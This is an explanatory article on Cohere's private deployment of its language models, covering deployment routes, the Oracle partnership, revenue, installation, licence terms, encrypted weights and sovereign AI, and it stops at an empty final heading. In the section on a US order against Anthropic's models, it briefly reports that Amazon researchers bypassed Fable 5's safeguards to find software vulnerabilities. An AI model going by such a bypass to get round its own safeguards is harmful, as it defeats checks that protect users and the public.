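# Cohere's private deployment model: licensing AI models that customers run themselves

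## What Cohere sells and who sells it

Cohere is a Toronto company that develops large language models, AI systems that read and write text, and sells them to businesses and governments. Former Google researchers founded it in 2019. Larger competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep their best models on servers that they or their cloud partners run, and customers send requests over a network. Cohere sells access this way too, but much of its income comes from what it calls private deployment, in which customers receive a copy of a model and run it on machines they control.

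A trained model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and suitable GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, can run the model without its developer. A customer can instead pay to use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The weights then stay with the developer or a cloud company.

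Suppose a bank's staff want to ask questions about confidential loan files. With API access, the bank's software finds the relevant passages and sends them with the question to the provider's servers, which return an answer. A contract can require the provider to delete the text, but the text has still left the bank. The bank also depends on the provider to keep offering the same model at an affordable price. If the bank holds the model's weights, it can keep the passages in-house, but it has to pay for the GPUs and the staff who maintain them.

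The bank gets its copy under a weight licence, a contract that lets it run the model on agreed terms while Cohere keeps ownership. By contrast, anyone may download open weights. Cohere released its flagship, Command A+, as open weights in May 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so a bank can run it without a sales contract. Private deployment customers pay for more than the weights. Cohere's *Private deployments* promises engineers who fit the model to the customer's needs, and the company also sells North, a workplace program that employees use to search internal data and give tasks to AI agents.

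### The routes to a Cohere model

According to Cohere's *Deployment Options*, a customer can use Cohere's own platform, a cloud company's AI service, or a private installation, either in the cloud or on its own hardware. In January 2026 Cohere added Model Vault, a service it runs on machines reserved for one customer. The table orders these routes roughly by how much the customer controls.

| Route | Who holds the weights | Who handles the customer's text | Who pays for the GPUs |
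|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere's API | Cohere | Cohere | Cohere, which recovers the cost through its prices |
| Managed cloud service (Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle) | The cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company, which bills for use or for reserved machines |
| Model Vault | Cohere | Cohere; in the Encrypted version, only the customer can read it | The customer, by the hour, through Cohere |
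| Virtual private cloud (VPC) | The customer, inside its cloud account | The customer, on the cloud company's machines | The customer, who rents them from the cloud company |
| On-premises | The customer | The customer | The customer, who buys them |
| Air-gapped | The customer | The customer, with no connection to outside networks | The customer, who buys them |

Cohere's API is the quickest option to start using. Cohere reserves the right to train on de-identified inputs from the systems it hosts, in limited circumstances and where its terms and the user's settings allow. Customers can opt out of sharing data, and a bank would want to do so immediately.

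A managed cloud service changes whom the bank has to trust. Bedrock is Amazon's service for running other companies' models. Amazon keeps each developer's models in accounts that the developer cannot enter, according to *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Cohere therefore never sees the loan files, but they do pass through Amazon's machines. Whether Amazon stores any of the text depends on the model. AWS says in the same document that it stores neither inputs nor outputs, but according to its *Data retention*, some developers require human review by Amazon as a condition of access to their models, and the customer must then accept that Amazon keeps text for that review. The bank has to check the setting for the model it wants.

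Models sold on cloud marketplaces are easily confused with private deployments. AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for other companies' software, sells Command A, a Cohere model from 2025. The model runs inside the buyer's own AWS account, but the buyer does not get a copy of it. AWS's *Security and intellectual property with Amazon SageMaker AI*, which covers the service that runs the model, says that buyers cannot reach or extract the model files or reach the underlying machines. The seller cannot see the buyer's data either, and Amazon cuts the running model off from the network. The buyer therefore gets much of the confidentiality of a private deployment but none of the independence of having a copy. It could not move the model to another cloud, and it would have nothing to fall back on if Cohere withdrew the product. Cohere's private deployments on AWS use different Amazon services, EC2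 and EKS, on which the customer manages the machines itself. Buyers who want the weights can look for those names in the offer.

With Model Vault, Cohere hosts the model weights instead of the customer. Cohere's *Model Vault Overview* describes dedicated GPUs in the United States, the European Union or Canada, and a default of keeping no prompts or responses. The Standard version protects data in transit and in storage, but not while the GPU is processing it. The Encrypted version also protects data during processing through confidential computing, a hardware technique that hides data from whoever operates the machine, and customers can verify the protection cryptographically. Cohere offers the Encrypted version only in the United States so far, which is a problem for European or Canadian banks that must keep their data at home. Model Vault also runs open models from other developers, including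 DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, in which case Cohere is selling computing and isolation rather than its own model.

In the remaining routes the customer holds the weights. A VPC is an isolated section of a cloud company's infrastructure under the customer's account, and Cohere will install there on Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle machines that meet its hardware requirements. On-premises means the customer's own building or data centre. Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* rates the protection of a VPC as "similar yet somewhat less rigorous" by comparison, presumably because another company still owns the hardware. According to the same document, buying machines can also be faster in a region where the cloud companies have run short of suitable GPUs. An air-gapped system is an on-premises system with no physical connection to outside networks. Cohere promises all private deployment customers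 that it has "zero access" to the data they process. In an air-gapped system the lack of an outside connection ensures this, but a VPC customer has to make sure that its own network settings do.

Customers can also combine the routes. Cohere's *Introducing Model Vault* (2026) says users of North can keep the application in their own VPC while Cohere runs the model. A firm could then truthfully say it had deployed North privately, even though it held no weights and sent its prompts to Cohere's service.

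Cohere's documentation gives two answers about how most customers use its models. *Deployment Options* says the company's own platform is the most common way to reach them, while the Command A+ page says most customers run models in their own environments. The two statements may refer to different groups, since anyone can sign up for a free trial key and few of those users will ever pay. Revenue is a better guide, and it points to private deployment.

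### Oracle

Oracle, the American database and business-software company, has been Cohere's most important sales channel. It bought a stake in June 2023 as part of a $270 million funding round that also included Nvidia and Salesforce Ventures (Cohere, 2023). The deal valued Cohere at about $2.2 billion. Data Center Dynamics compared the deal with Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, but noted that Microsoft had exclusive rights to resell OpenAI's products on its cloud, while Cohere described itself as "cloud agnostic", free to sell through anyone.

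Within days, Larry Ellison, Oracle's founder, told investors that Oracle and Cohere were building a service that would let businesses train customised models on their private data, VentureBeat reported. In September 2023 Oracle said the service would also supply the generative AI in its business applications: Fusion, which covers finance, personnel and supply chains; NetSuite; and the health-care software Cerner.

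Oracle carried out much of that plan, at least for Fusion. In April 2026 it counted more than 100 AI uses in Fusion that run on Cohere models, available to over 14,000 corporate customers (Oracle, 2026). It is unclear how many of those customers use the features, but they far outnumber Cohere's own customers, of whom there were 300 six months later. An accountant who has Fusion summarise a purchase order may be using a Cohere model without knowing it, and the accountant's employer needs no contract with Cohere and receives no weights.

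Software developers can also use the same models directly through Oracle's cloud. Until April 2026 they had to rewrite any code written for Cohere's own API. Oracle then added support for Cohere's software development kit, so moving an application now takes little more than swapping one component. Requests stay within the customer's tenancy, its separate part of Oracle's cloud, and the service has US government security authorisations, including one for defence work. An agency that already buys from Oracle can therefore get a Cohere model much faster than it could through a new supplier contract.

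Cohere is no longer the only company supplying AI models through Oracle. The TechTarget article that announced the arrival of Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, on Oracle's service also described Oracle as "a major investor in Cohere". Oracle's *OCI Enterprise AI Features* now lists models from Cohere, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, all available through one interface, so a customer can easily try a rival. Oracle has also opened its business applications to other suppliers. *Oracle put its cloud rival's AI inside its business apps* (Dina, 2026) reports that Oracle arranged in July 2026 to bring Google's Gemini into them, and on 27 October Oracle (2026) announced a "major new collaboration" with OpenAI.

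In late 2026, Oracle is most safely described as a large distributor of Cohere's models that also offers competing ones. It was still adding Cohere models in January 2026, including two that Cohere had released the previous summer, according to Oracle's *New Cohere Command A Reasoning and Vision in OCI Generative AI* (2026). Oracle's financial tie to Cohere is less clear. BetaKit's *Cohere secures $500 million USD at $6.8-billion valuation* names Nvidia, AMD and Salesforce Ventures among the returning investors in Cohere's August 2025 round, but not Oracle. A shareholder can skip a round and keep its shares, so Oracle's absence proves little.

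### Other partners and customers

Cohere's lists of partners mix firms that use its models with firms that may resell them. Its web page for private deployments shows the logos of Dell, SAP, Fujitsu and LG CNS beside those of two banks, RBC and TD, and consultancies such as Accenture, and presents them all as companies that trust Cohere. A reseller takes the order and bills the customer, an integrator connects the model to the customer's files and login system, and a customer runs the model for its own staff. These roles matter to a buyer because they affect which firm to contact when something breaks.

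RBC, the Royal Bank of Canada, is clearly a customer. Wang's (2025) *AI firm Cohere doubles annualized revenue to $100 million on enterprise focus* reports that RBC and the Korean group LG were testing North in the spring of 2025, and names the Japanese technology company Fujitsu as a customer. Dina's (2026) *‘Frontier fatalism’* includes RBC, Fujitsu and the accounting and consulting firm PwC in a customer list from October 2026. Dell and SAP are in a looser category, since PYMNTS's *Startup Cohere Raises $500 Million for Its AI Model for Enterprises* reports only that Cohere said it was "working with" them.

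What a partner can add depends largely on its business. Dell makes the servers that an on-premises customer has to buy. SAP competes with Oracle in business software and could give Cohere similar access to company records. LG CNS and Fujitsu install and run computer systems for other firms, so either could act as integrator in its home market, and PwC could do the same for its clients. But a partner's logo doesn't show which of these things the company has agreed to do. A buyer who comes to Cohere through a partner should ask who signs the licence and who is responsible for the model once it is running.

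### Revenue and margins

Cohere started with an API, which it opened to the public in 2022, and turned towards regulated industries as ChatGPT won over consumers and Claude won over developers, according to *Cohere at $150M ARR* by Sacra, a firm that estimates private companies' finances. In 2023 Cohere told investors to expect $444.3 million in annualised revenue (current revenue projected over a full year) by December 2024. BetaKit's *Cohere revenue reports paint mixed picture of growth* recounts that the news site The Information put the actual figure at $70 million in February 2025. Cohere had shifted its focus to private deployments for banks, hospitals and governments in the third quarter of 2024. That December its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told staff that it would favour smaller, tailored models over ever larger ones.

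The change shifted computing costs from Cohere to its customers. When Cohere serves a model through its API, it pays for the GPU time each request uses, so its costs rise with its sales. Under a weight licence, the customer supplies the GPUs and Cohere collects a fee, mostly through long-term contracts. According to Digital Today's summary of a CNBC report, Cohere calls this a "capital-efficient model" and puts the savings into research and winning customers. The arrangement also raises gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product. Wang reported for Reuters in May 2025 that margins on private deployments reached 80%. The company-wide average in 2025 was about 70%, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR*, which draws on CNBC's account of an investor memo.

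If private deployment made up 85% of revenue at a gross margin of 80%, and Cohere's overall gross margin was 70%, the remaining 15% of revenue had a margin of only about 13%. This estimate is rough because the dates of the figures do not match exactly, and 80% was probably a high point, so the true gap is likely to be smaller. It still suggests that the licences produce most of Cohere's gross profit. Gross margin leaves out most of the cost of research and of training new models, however, and Cohere is not yet profitable. Gomez has spoken of reaching profit by 2029.

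The 85% figure comes from the same May 2025 Reuters report, in which Cohere told Wang that private deployments made up roughly 85% of its "business". Sacra now presents it as a current share of revenue, next to figures from October 2026. Cohere has launched Model Vault and given away the weights of its flagship model since May 2025, so the share could have risen or fallen.

Cohere's annualised revenue passed $100 million in May 2025 and reached roughly $240 million by the end of that year, according to the investor memo that CNBC saw. In October 2026 Cohere said that its recurring revenue had grown by more than 165% in the year to the end of September, Dina reported, but it gave no dollar figure. Sacra's estimate for October 2025 was $150 million, and growth of 165% on that base gives close to $400 million. This is the best available guess, but it is no more reliable than Sacra's estimate.

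Cohere says its customer count rose twentyfold in a year to 300, which implies about 15 customers in the autumn of 2025. Its private deployments page alone shows 21 logos, so either some of those companies do not count as customers or Cohere is counting something narrower. In either case, dividing revenue by 300 would be an unreliable way to estimate the price of a typical contract.

### When a licence costs less than the API

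Cohere does not publish the price of a weight licence, so a buyer who wants to compare it with API access has to assume one. The sum itself is simple:

break-even tokens per month = fixed monthly cost ÷ API price per token

A token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Suppose the bank wants Command A, which has 111 billion weights and runs on two GPUs. Cohere charges $34.25 an hour for the software in AWS Marketplace's *Command A (A100)*. I assume the bank's licence costs the same, though a negotiated one may cost much more or much less. For hardware, I assume two Nvidia H100 chips at $2.39 an hour each, the March 2026 price of VESSL AI, a GPU rental company. The total is $39.03 an hour, or about $28,500 for a 730-hour month.

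CostBench's *All Cohere API Plans & Pricing* lists Command A's API price as $2.50 per million tokens that the customer sends and $10 per million that the model writes. With three tokens sent for each one written, the average is about $4.38 per million. At that price, $28,500 a month buys 6.5 billion tokens, and the API is cheaper below that volume. A bank with 10,000 employees would reach it if each employee asked about eight questions every working day, at 4,000 tokens a question.

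The break-even point depends on the mix of input and output tokens. Searching loan files means sending long passages and getting short answers back. If 95% of the tokens are input, the average API price drops to under $2.90 per million and the break-even point rises to nearly 10 billion tokens a month. Processing 6.5 billion tokens a month during office hours alone would also mean handling more than 10,000 a second, which may be beyond a single pair of GPUs. A second pair, perhaps with a second licence fee, would raise the break-even point further. The calculation also leaves out staff, spare machines and electricity for a bank that owns its hardware.

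Model Vault comes out at almost the same level. Cohere's *Standard Vault Pricing* lists Command A at $40 an hour, or $29,200 a month. This rate is only a guide, because Cohere's *Supported Models* bases the bill on each GPU instead of each running copy of the model. The comparison can't be made for Command A+, because Cohere sends production users to Model Vault and quotes them no per-token price.

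In the worked example, the software makes up nearly nine-tenths of the monthly cost, and the GPUs make up about $3,500 of it. A bank that downloaded the open weights of Command A+, which also fits on two H100s, would pay only for the GPUs and its own engineers.

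## Installing a licensed model: delivery, hardware and contract

A bank that buys a weight licence installs the model itself, with Cohere's engineers available to help. Cohere sends the components once the bank signs the contract, and says set-up typically takes less than a day. That estimate can only cover the software, because ordering GPUs and passing the bank's security review usually take much longer.

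### From licence key to first answer

According to Cohere's *Private Deployment*, the customer receives a licence key and a list of the container images it unlocks. A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run. Cohere's images contain the model, the software that runs it on GPUs, an API for sending requests to the model, and a tool for fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples. Cohere also tells the customer which GPUs to use, how many, how to link them and which driver versions to install.

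Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments* describes the next steps. Cohere distributes the container images through an online store, called a registry, run by the company Replicated. The bank opens its firewall to two of Replicated's addresses, enters its licence ID as both username and password, and downloads the images. Since the ID is the only credential, the bank should guard it like a password.

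The bank can then copy the images wherever it needs them. For an air-gapped network, an engineer downloads them on a connected machine, transfers them by a method the bank's security rules allow, and loads them into a registry inside the network. The engineer must also point the set-up file to that internal registry, because Cohere wrote its sample file for a connected network.

On a single machine, one command starts the model in Docker, a common program for running containers. The engineer then sends a test request to an address on the same machine, and a Command model replies with text. Neither the start command nor the test request in Cohere's guide includes the licence ID. Larger installations use Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. The bank's own programs can use Cohere's ordinary software kit if they set the address to that of the private installation and use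 a blank API key, according to Cohere's *Private Deployment Usage*.

The download is the only step in the documented procedure that needs an outside connection, and the model can start and answer questions without one. Each update requires a new download, which an air-gapped customer has to carry into its network.

A customer with a connected network can skip the internal copy and let its machines fetch images from Cohere's registry as needed. This saves work but leaves the customer dependent on Cohere. If the licence ID stopped working, machines already running the model could continue, but a replacement machine couldn't download it. Any customer that wants a private deployment for its independence should keep its own copy of the images, even if it doesn't need an air gap.

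### How much hardware Command A+ needs

Cohere publishes the size of Command A+, so a buyer can estimate the hardware it needs before talking to a salesperson. The model has 218 billion parameters, or weights, most of which belong to 128 groups called experts. For each token, the model selects eight experts and also uses one that all tokens share. Only about 25 billion parameters are active at a time, which makes the model faster than its size suggests. But all 218 billion have to be in GPU memory, because the next token may need different experts.

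The memory that the weights take up depends on how many bits the computer uses to store each one:

memory in GB = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The weights take up 436 GB at 16 bits. The table compares the sizes of this version and two smaller ones with the minimum hardware listed in Cohere Labs' model card, *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*. An Nvidia H100 has 80 GB of memory, and the newer B200 has about 180 GB.

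| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | Minimum with H100s | Minimum with B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 436 GB | 8 GPUs (640 GB) | 4 GPUs (about 720 GB) |
| 8 | 218 GB | 4 GPUs (320 GB) | 2 GPUs (about 360 GB) |
| 4 | At least 109 GB | 2 GPUs (160 GB) | 1 GPU (about 180 GB) |

Six H100s have enough memory for the 16-bit weights, but the model card specifies eight. One reason is that the model also needs memory for the intermediate results it stores for every token in every open conversation. Long loan files or many simultaneous users can fill that memory quickly. Engineers also tend to split models across two, four or eight GPUs, because the calculations divide evenly that way.

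The 4-bit figure is a lower limit because Cohere Labs reduced only the experts to 4 bits and kept the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, at full precision. On two H100s, the model's weights therefore leave less than 51 GB for everything else.

Storing weights in fewer bits can make a model less accurate. To limit the loss, Cohere Labs trained the 4-bit version to imitate the full-precision one. It reports negligible differences on benchmarks and recommends the 4-bit version for most uses. Using two H100s instead of eight saves about $10,500 a month at the rental price in the cost example above. A bank could reasonably start with the 4-bit version and check its answers on the bank's own documents. It should also test the system under a realistic load, since the minimum hardware can run the model but may be too little for thousands of employees.

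### What the licence allows

The bank's contract determines what it may do with its copy of the model. Cohere publishes a Client License Agreement, dated 20 July 2026, for customers who get its products through a resale partner or as part of a partner's product. The agreement takes effect when the customer first uses the software, even if nobody has signed it. Contracts signed directly with Cohere may differ, and a large bank or a government would probably negotiate, but the agreement is still a useful guide to Cohere's starting terms.

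The licence is revocable and non-transferable, and it covers only internal business use by the customer's employees and contractors. The customer may not give third parties access, so a chatbot for a bank's account holders would seem to need separate permission. Cohere's marketplace terms of 22 July 2026, which apply when a cloud company hosts the model, do let customers build applications on it and offer them to outsiders. A licence for North includes the models that North needs, but the customer can't use those models in other software unless the order allows it.

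The agreement also forbids customers to modify, decompile or reverse engineer the products. It defines modifications to include customisations and adaptations, which on a plain reading covers fine-tuning. Cohere advertises fine-tuning as a benefit of private deployment, so it presumably does not mean to forbid it, but a bank that plans to fine-tune would be safer getting written permission.

The bank should also settle who owns the fine-tuned model. In its July 2025 terms for Microsoft's Azure cloud, Cohere gave up any claim to changes resulting solely from fine-tuning on a customer's data. Neither the 2026 marketplace terms nor the Client License Agreement contains that clause. Under both 2026 documents, Cohere's promise to defend customers against copyright claims over the model's output does not cover claims caused by fine-tuning.

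Customers may not use the model or its output to build a competing product or to generate training data for large language models. They also may not use it for the benefit of a direct competitor, which includes any company that offers such models for licence or sale. Most banks can accept these terms, but a technology group that trains its own models would have to keep that work separate from its use of Cohere's.

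Nobody in Belarus, China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Syria may use the products, and Cohere can add other places by notifying the customer. An international bank would therefore have to block access for its Hong Kong staff even if the servers were in London.

Since Cohere cannot observe a private copy directly, it relies on reports and inspections to enforce these rules. The customer must complete usage reports but can leave out confidential information from its data. Cohere, the partner or an outside auditor may inspect how the customer uses the products, on ten days' written notice, until a year after the licence ends. The reports can also affect the price. If a customer licenses North by the number of tokens it processes per minute, one peak above the limit adds an extra fee for the rest of the term.

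The agreement is hard to reconcile with Cohere's promise of "zero access" to customer data, because it grants Cohere an irrevocable right to access, collect and store the customer's inputs in order to provide the products and check that the customer is following the rules. Cohere can't reach the inputs on an isolated system unless the customer hands them over, but an auditor might ask for them. A bank with confidential loan files has good reason to negotiate a narrower clause before accepting the agreement.

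The customer alone is responsible for securing the environment where the model runs. It must treat the model as Cohere's confidential information, but the agreement doesn't prescribe specific safeguards, such as limits on which employees can copy the files. The customer is also responsible for checking the model's answers. Cohere provides the products "as is" and generally limits its liability to what the customer paid for them over the previous 12 months.

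The partner provides technical support, but doesn't have to support a customer that is more than two updates behind. The agreement sets no schedule for updates, so a customer could fall that far behind quickly if Cohere released several in a short time. Keeping up is especially hard for air-gapped customers, who have to bring in each update by hand as well as test it.

Cohere can also change the agreement by posting a new version on its website, with no minimum notice, whereas marketplace customers get 30 days. For a bank planning to run a system for years, this may be the worst term in the document, because it lets Cohere change any of the others. A customer with enough bargaining power should ask to fix the terms for the length of its contract.

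### Can Cohere switch off a private copy?

Aidan Gomez presents private deployment as protection against a supplier cutting off access. In *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026), he says customers can run Cohere's models on systems disconnected from the internet, where Cohere has no remote access and "no ability to revoke service".

This claim fits the technology described in Cohere's installation guide. Once the images are inside an air-gapped network, the documented procedure requires no contact with Cohere, and Cohere has no connection through which to send a command. But the claim applies only to disconnected systems. In a VPC, the cloud provider can still shut down the machines.

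The claim is wrong as a description of the customer's legal rights under the Client License Agreement. The licence lasts only as long as the customer's subscription. Cohere can end it sooner if the customer becomes insolvent or fails to correct a material breach within 14 days of notice. It can suspend access when it determines that the customer has broken the rules on use, and the agreement sets no period for correcting the violation. It can also suspend or terminate access over a suspected breach of export or sanctions law. If another company alleges that part of the product infringes its intellectual property, Cohere can tell the customer to stop using that part.

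When the licence ends, the customer must stop using the products immediately, delete them within five calendar days and, if Cohere asks, certify that it has done so. A bank would almost certainly comply, because its auditors would object to unlicensed software and Cohere could sue. A government in a serious dispute might keep an isolated model running and argue about the contract later. The model would still work, but the government could expect no more updates or support.

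Private deployment therefore protects a customer well against a sudden shutdown, but much less well against losing the right to use the model. Protection against a shutdown is valuable by itself to a hospital that depends on a model overnight. But five days is very little time to replace a model that a whole organisation uses, so the customer still needs a fallback. Users of Command A+ have an unusually good one because they can install the same model's open-weight release under its separate Apache 2.0 licence, though they would still lose North and any other licensed software.

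The agreement allows Cohere to build in measures that verify use or prevent unauthorised use. Cohere's installation guide does not describe any such check, but one may still exist. An expiry check could work even on an air-gapped machine, since software can compare the expiry date with the machine's own clock. A buyer should ask Cohere to state in writing what happens when the licence expires, and can also run the model on a disconnected test machine with the clock set past the expiry date.

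Customers who use a Cohere model through a cloud marketplace have no comparable protection. Under the marketplace terms, Cohere can have the cloud company suspend access if a customer doesn't correct a material breach or pay an overdue bill within 14 days, or sooner if Cohere sees a risk of irreparable harm. Cohere also doesn't have to keep a version on the marketplace once it is no longer one of the two most recent updates, so a bank could lose access to a version it has tested thoroughly even if it has followed the terms.

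### Encrypted weights on the customer's hardware

A developer can put a model in a customer's building without letting the customer read or copy the weights. This relies on confidential computing, the hardware protection that Cohere also uses in the Encrypted version of Model Vault. Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* describes how it works. The developer sends the customer an encrypted model, which runs inside a confidential virtual machine whose memory the rest of the computer cannot read. Before the model can start, the hardware produces signed evidence of exactly which software is running. A separate service checks this evidence, a step called attestation, and releases the decryption key only if the software matches an approved version. The customer can then use the model, but the customer's administrators see only encrypted files.

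According to Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, the protection does not cover physical attacks or side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing or power use. Both exclusions matter when the machine is in the customer's own building. The customer can also switch the machine off at any time, but this does not reveal the weights.

Google uses confidential virtual machines for one on-premises version of its Gemini models. The customer buys and maintains the hardware, while Google supplies and manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. (GDC is Google Distributed Cloud, a product line for running Google's cloud software on customers' premises.) Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* specifies the Dell server model, its eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and its power cords. The customer must open its firewall to Google's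 attestation and management services, and a Google technician visits to complete the installation.

The system needs a constant internet connection so that Google can keep verifying it. Google Cloud says that if the connection fails for more than 30 minutes in a row, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. Prompts can stay within the bank's network, but Google could probably stop the model by refusing to verify it. A bank with a private Cohere deployment could keep working through an internet outage that would shut down this version of Gemini.

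Google also sells an air-gapped version. Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, describes it as fully disconnected and says it runs on hardware supplied by Google. The 30-minute rule cannot apply to this version because it never connects to Google. Google must protect the weights in some other way, which Sambi does not describe. A buyer comparing the two companies should specify which Gemini product it means, since only the connected one is known to shut down when it loses contact with Google.

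Kerner reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026) that Cohere uses confidential computing in Model Vault to protect customers' data. Cohere's guide to private deployment describes no equivalent protection for the model's weights. The customer downloads an image and can copy it freely within its own systems, which makes the model easy to move to new hardware and to keep running in isolation. Cohere therefore relies mainly on the contract and the customer's own security to keep its weights from spreading.

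## How much independence the customer gains

Cohere markets private deployment as sovereign AI, which broadly means AI that a state or organisation can keep using on its own terms. People use the term to mean very different things. Cohere's *Sovereign AI in Germany* (December 2026) cites a study that Cohere commissioned from the research firm IDC, in which one in three business leaders struggled to explain the term in their own words.

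### What people mean by sovereign AI

The least demanding meaning of sovereignty is that data stays in the country. A German bank can meet that standard for its confidential loan files by renting an American company's servers in Frankfurt. A stricter meaning is that the customer operates the system itself, which is what private deployment mainly offers. Others use the word to mean freedom from foreign law, which is harder to get because a foreign government may have power over the company that owns the servers, wherever they are. Some governments want the supplier to be domestically owned. The most demanding meaning is the ability to train new models at home, which takes researchers, data and a lot of computing power. Nolan points out that the term's vagueness lets governments and companies claim progress on sovereignty without committing to the harder versions.

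IDC's broad definition covers an organisation's freedom to choose and control how its AI, including the underlying technology, is developed, deployed, operated, maintained and governed. A Cohere licence gives the bank a lot of control over deployment and operation, but Cohere still develops the model and the bank still has to buy chips from someone. A buyer will learn more than the label conveys by asking who can cut off access, who can read the data, who can compel its disclosure, who supplies the next version and who supplies the chips.

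### The US order against Fable and Mythos

Customers can quickly lose access to a model they rent, as a US government order showed in June 2026. On 9 June the American developer Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a government letter on 12 June ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

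Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

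The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said exporting them no longer required a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 at first returned only for the approved American organisations, while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government, including access for foreign partners.

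The order is therefore no longer in force, but Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, which include reporting malicious activity to the US government. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Some European lawmakers said Washington had a "kill switch". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes another possible shutdown as a risk to Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

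On 23 June, while most customers were still cut off, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told Nolan that renting AI from a foreign provider is a national security risk because the provider or its government can revoke access. He argued that countries should "fully control" the systems they depend on, starting with domestically controlled data centres, chips and power.

The June order is good evidence for the first half of that argument. Customers had no warning, and most went without Fable for nearly three weeks. A bank running its own copy of another model would have been unaffected. But the order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so many customers still had service, at lower quality. Private deployment could not have given them Fable either, because Anthropic does not give customers its weights. A private copy protects a customer's access to the model it already has, which may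 be much weaker than the best one available.

Cohere is also a foreign provider to a ministry in Berlin or Tokyo. Canada could restrict exports of Cohere's models, much as the United States restricted Anthropic's, and Cohere's standard agreement lets it suspend customers over suspected breaches of export law. But a copy already on the ministry's servers would keep running.

### The same model in three places

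The table applies the five questions to a Cohere model that the German bank installs in its own account on an American cloud, on its own connected servers, or on an air-gapped system.

| Question | American cloud (VPC) | Own servers | Air-gapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cut off access? | The cloud company, including on US government orders | Nobody remotely, if the bank keeps its own copy of the files; Cohere can end the licence | Nobody remotely; Cohere can end the licence |
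| Who can read the data? | The bank, and potentially the cloud company | The bank, and anyone who breaks into its network | The bank, and anyone who gets physical access |
| Who can compel disclosure? | Authorities with power over the bank or the cloud company | Authorities with power over the bank | Authorities with power over the bank |
| Who supplies the next version? | Cohere | Cohere | Cohere, but staff must carry it in |
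| Who supplies the chips? | The cloud company | Chipmakers, subject to US export rules | Chipmakers, subject to US export rules |

The customer gains the most independence by leaving the American cloud. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities order a company under their jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is in Frankfurt. Encrypting stored files helps if only the bank has the keys, but an ordinary GPU has to process the text unencrypted. Once the bank uses its own servers, investigators have to go to the bank for the data. German courts can still compel it to disclose its records, and American courts may be able to as well if it has a branch in New York.

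An air gap adds much less independence. It prevents an intruder from stealing loan files over the network, which may be reason enough for a defence ministry to use one, but it doesn't protect against a court order.

A managed cloud service would give the customer less independence than any of the three. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft lost it too. Buying from a separate cloud company therefore does little to protect customers in a dispute between the developer and a government.

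In all three places, the bank depends on Cohere for new models. Its copy will keep working if Cohere fails or a government blocks exports, but it will fall behind newer models, which a bank that has built its procedures around AI agents may find hard to accept after a year or two. Private deployment doesn't give the bank, or Germany, the ability to train a replacement.

### American control over chips

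Cohere specifies Nvidia GPUs for its flagship model, so a customer that avoids American clouds still needs American chips. The US government tightened its control over these chips in November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the new rule should stop buyers from evading export controls by renting computing in third countries. Data centres now need a licence to use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China. The US government thus claims some control over what foreign owners do with American chips after buying them.

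The rule also affects buyers with no connection to China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now need a US licence, because American officials fear that buyers there will divert them. Qualifying companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. A Brazilian bank that wants its own servers may therefore have to wait for a licence, while an American cloud company could equip a data centre in São Paulo without one. This could push Brazilian buyers towards American clouds, which sovereign AI is supposed to help them avoid.

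The main risk from export rules is that a customer won't be able to add or replace GPUs. The rules don't shut down GPUs it already runs. A government worried about this can buy spare machines in advance, though few will buy many at these prices.

Gomez accepts that most countries will never own every layer. He told Nolan that democracies should share capacity through alliances and back a few "champions" instead of spreading their money. That makes sense given the cost of training, but it is in some tension with his warning against single points of failure. If several countries rely on one champion, its failure would hurt all of them, so they would be safer if they could still switch to another developer's model.

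### Germany's merger and Canada's stake

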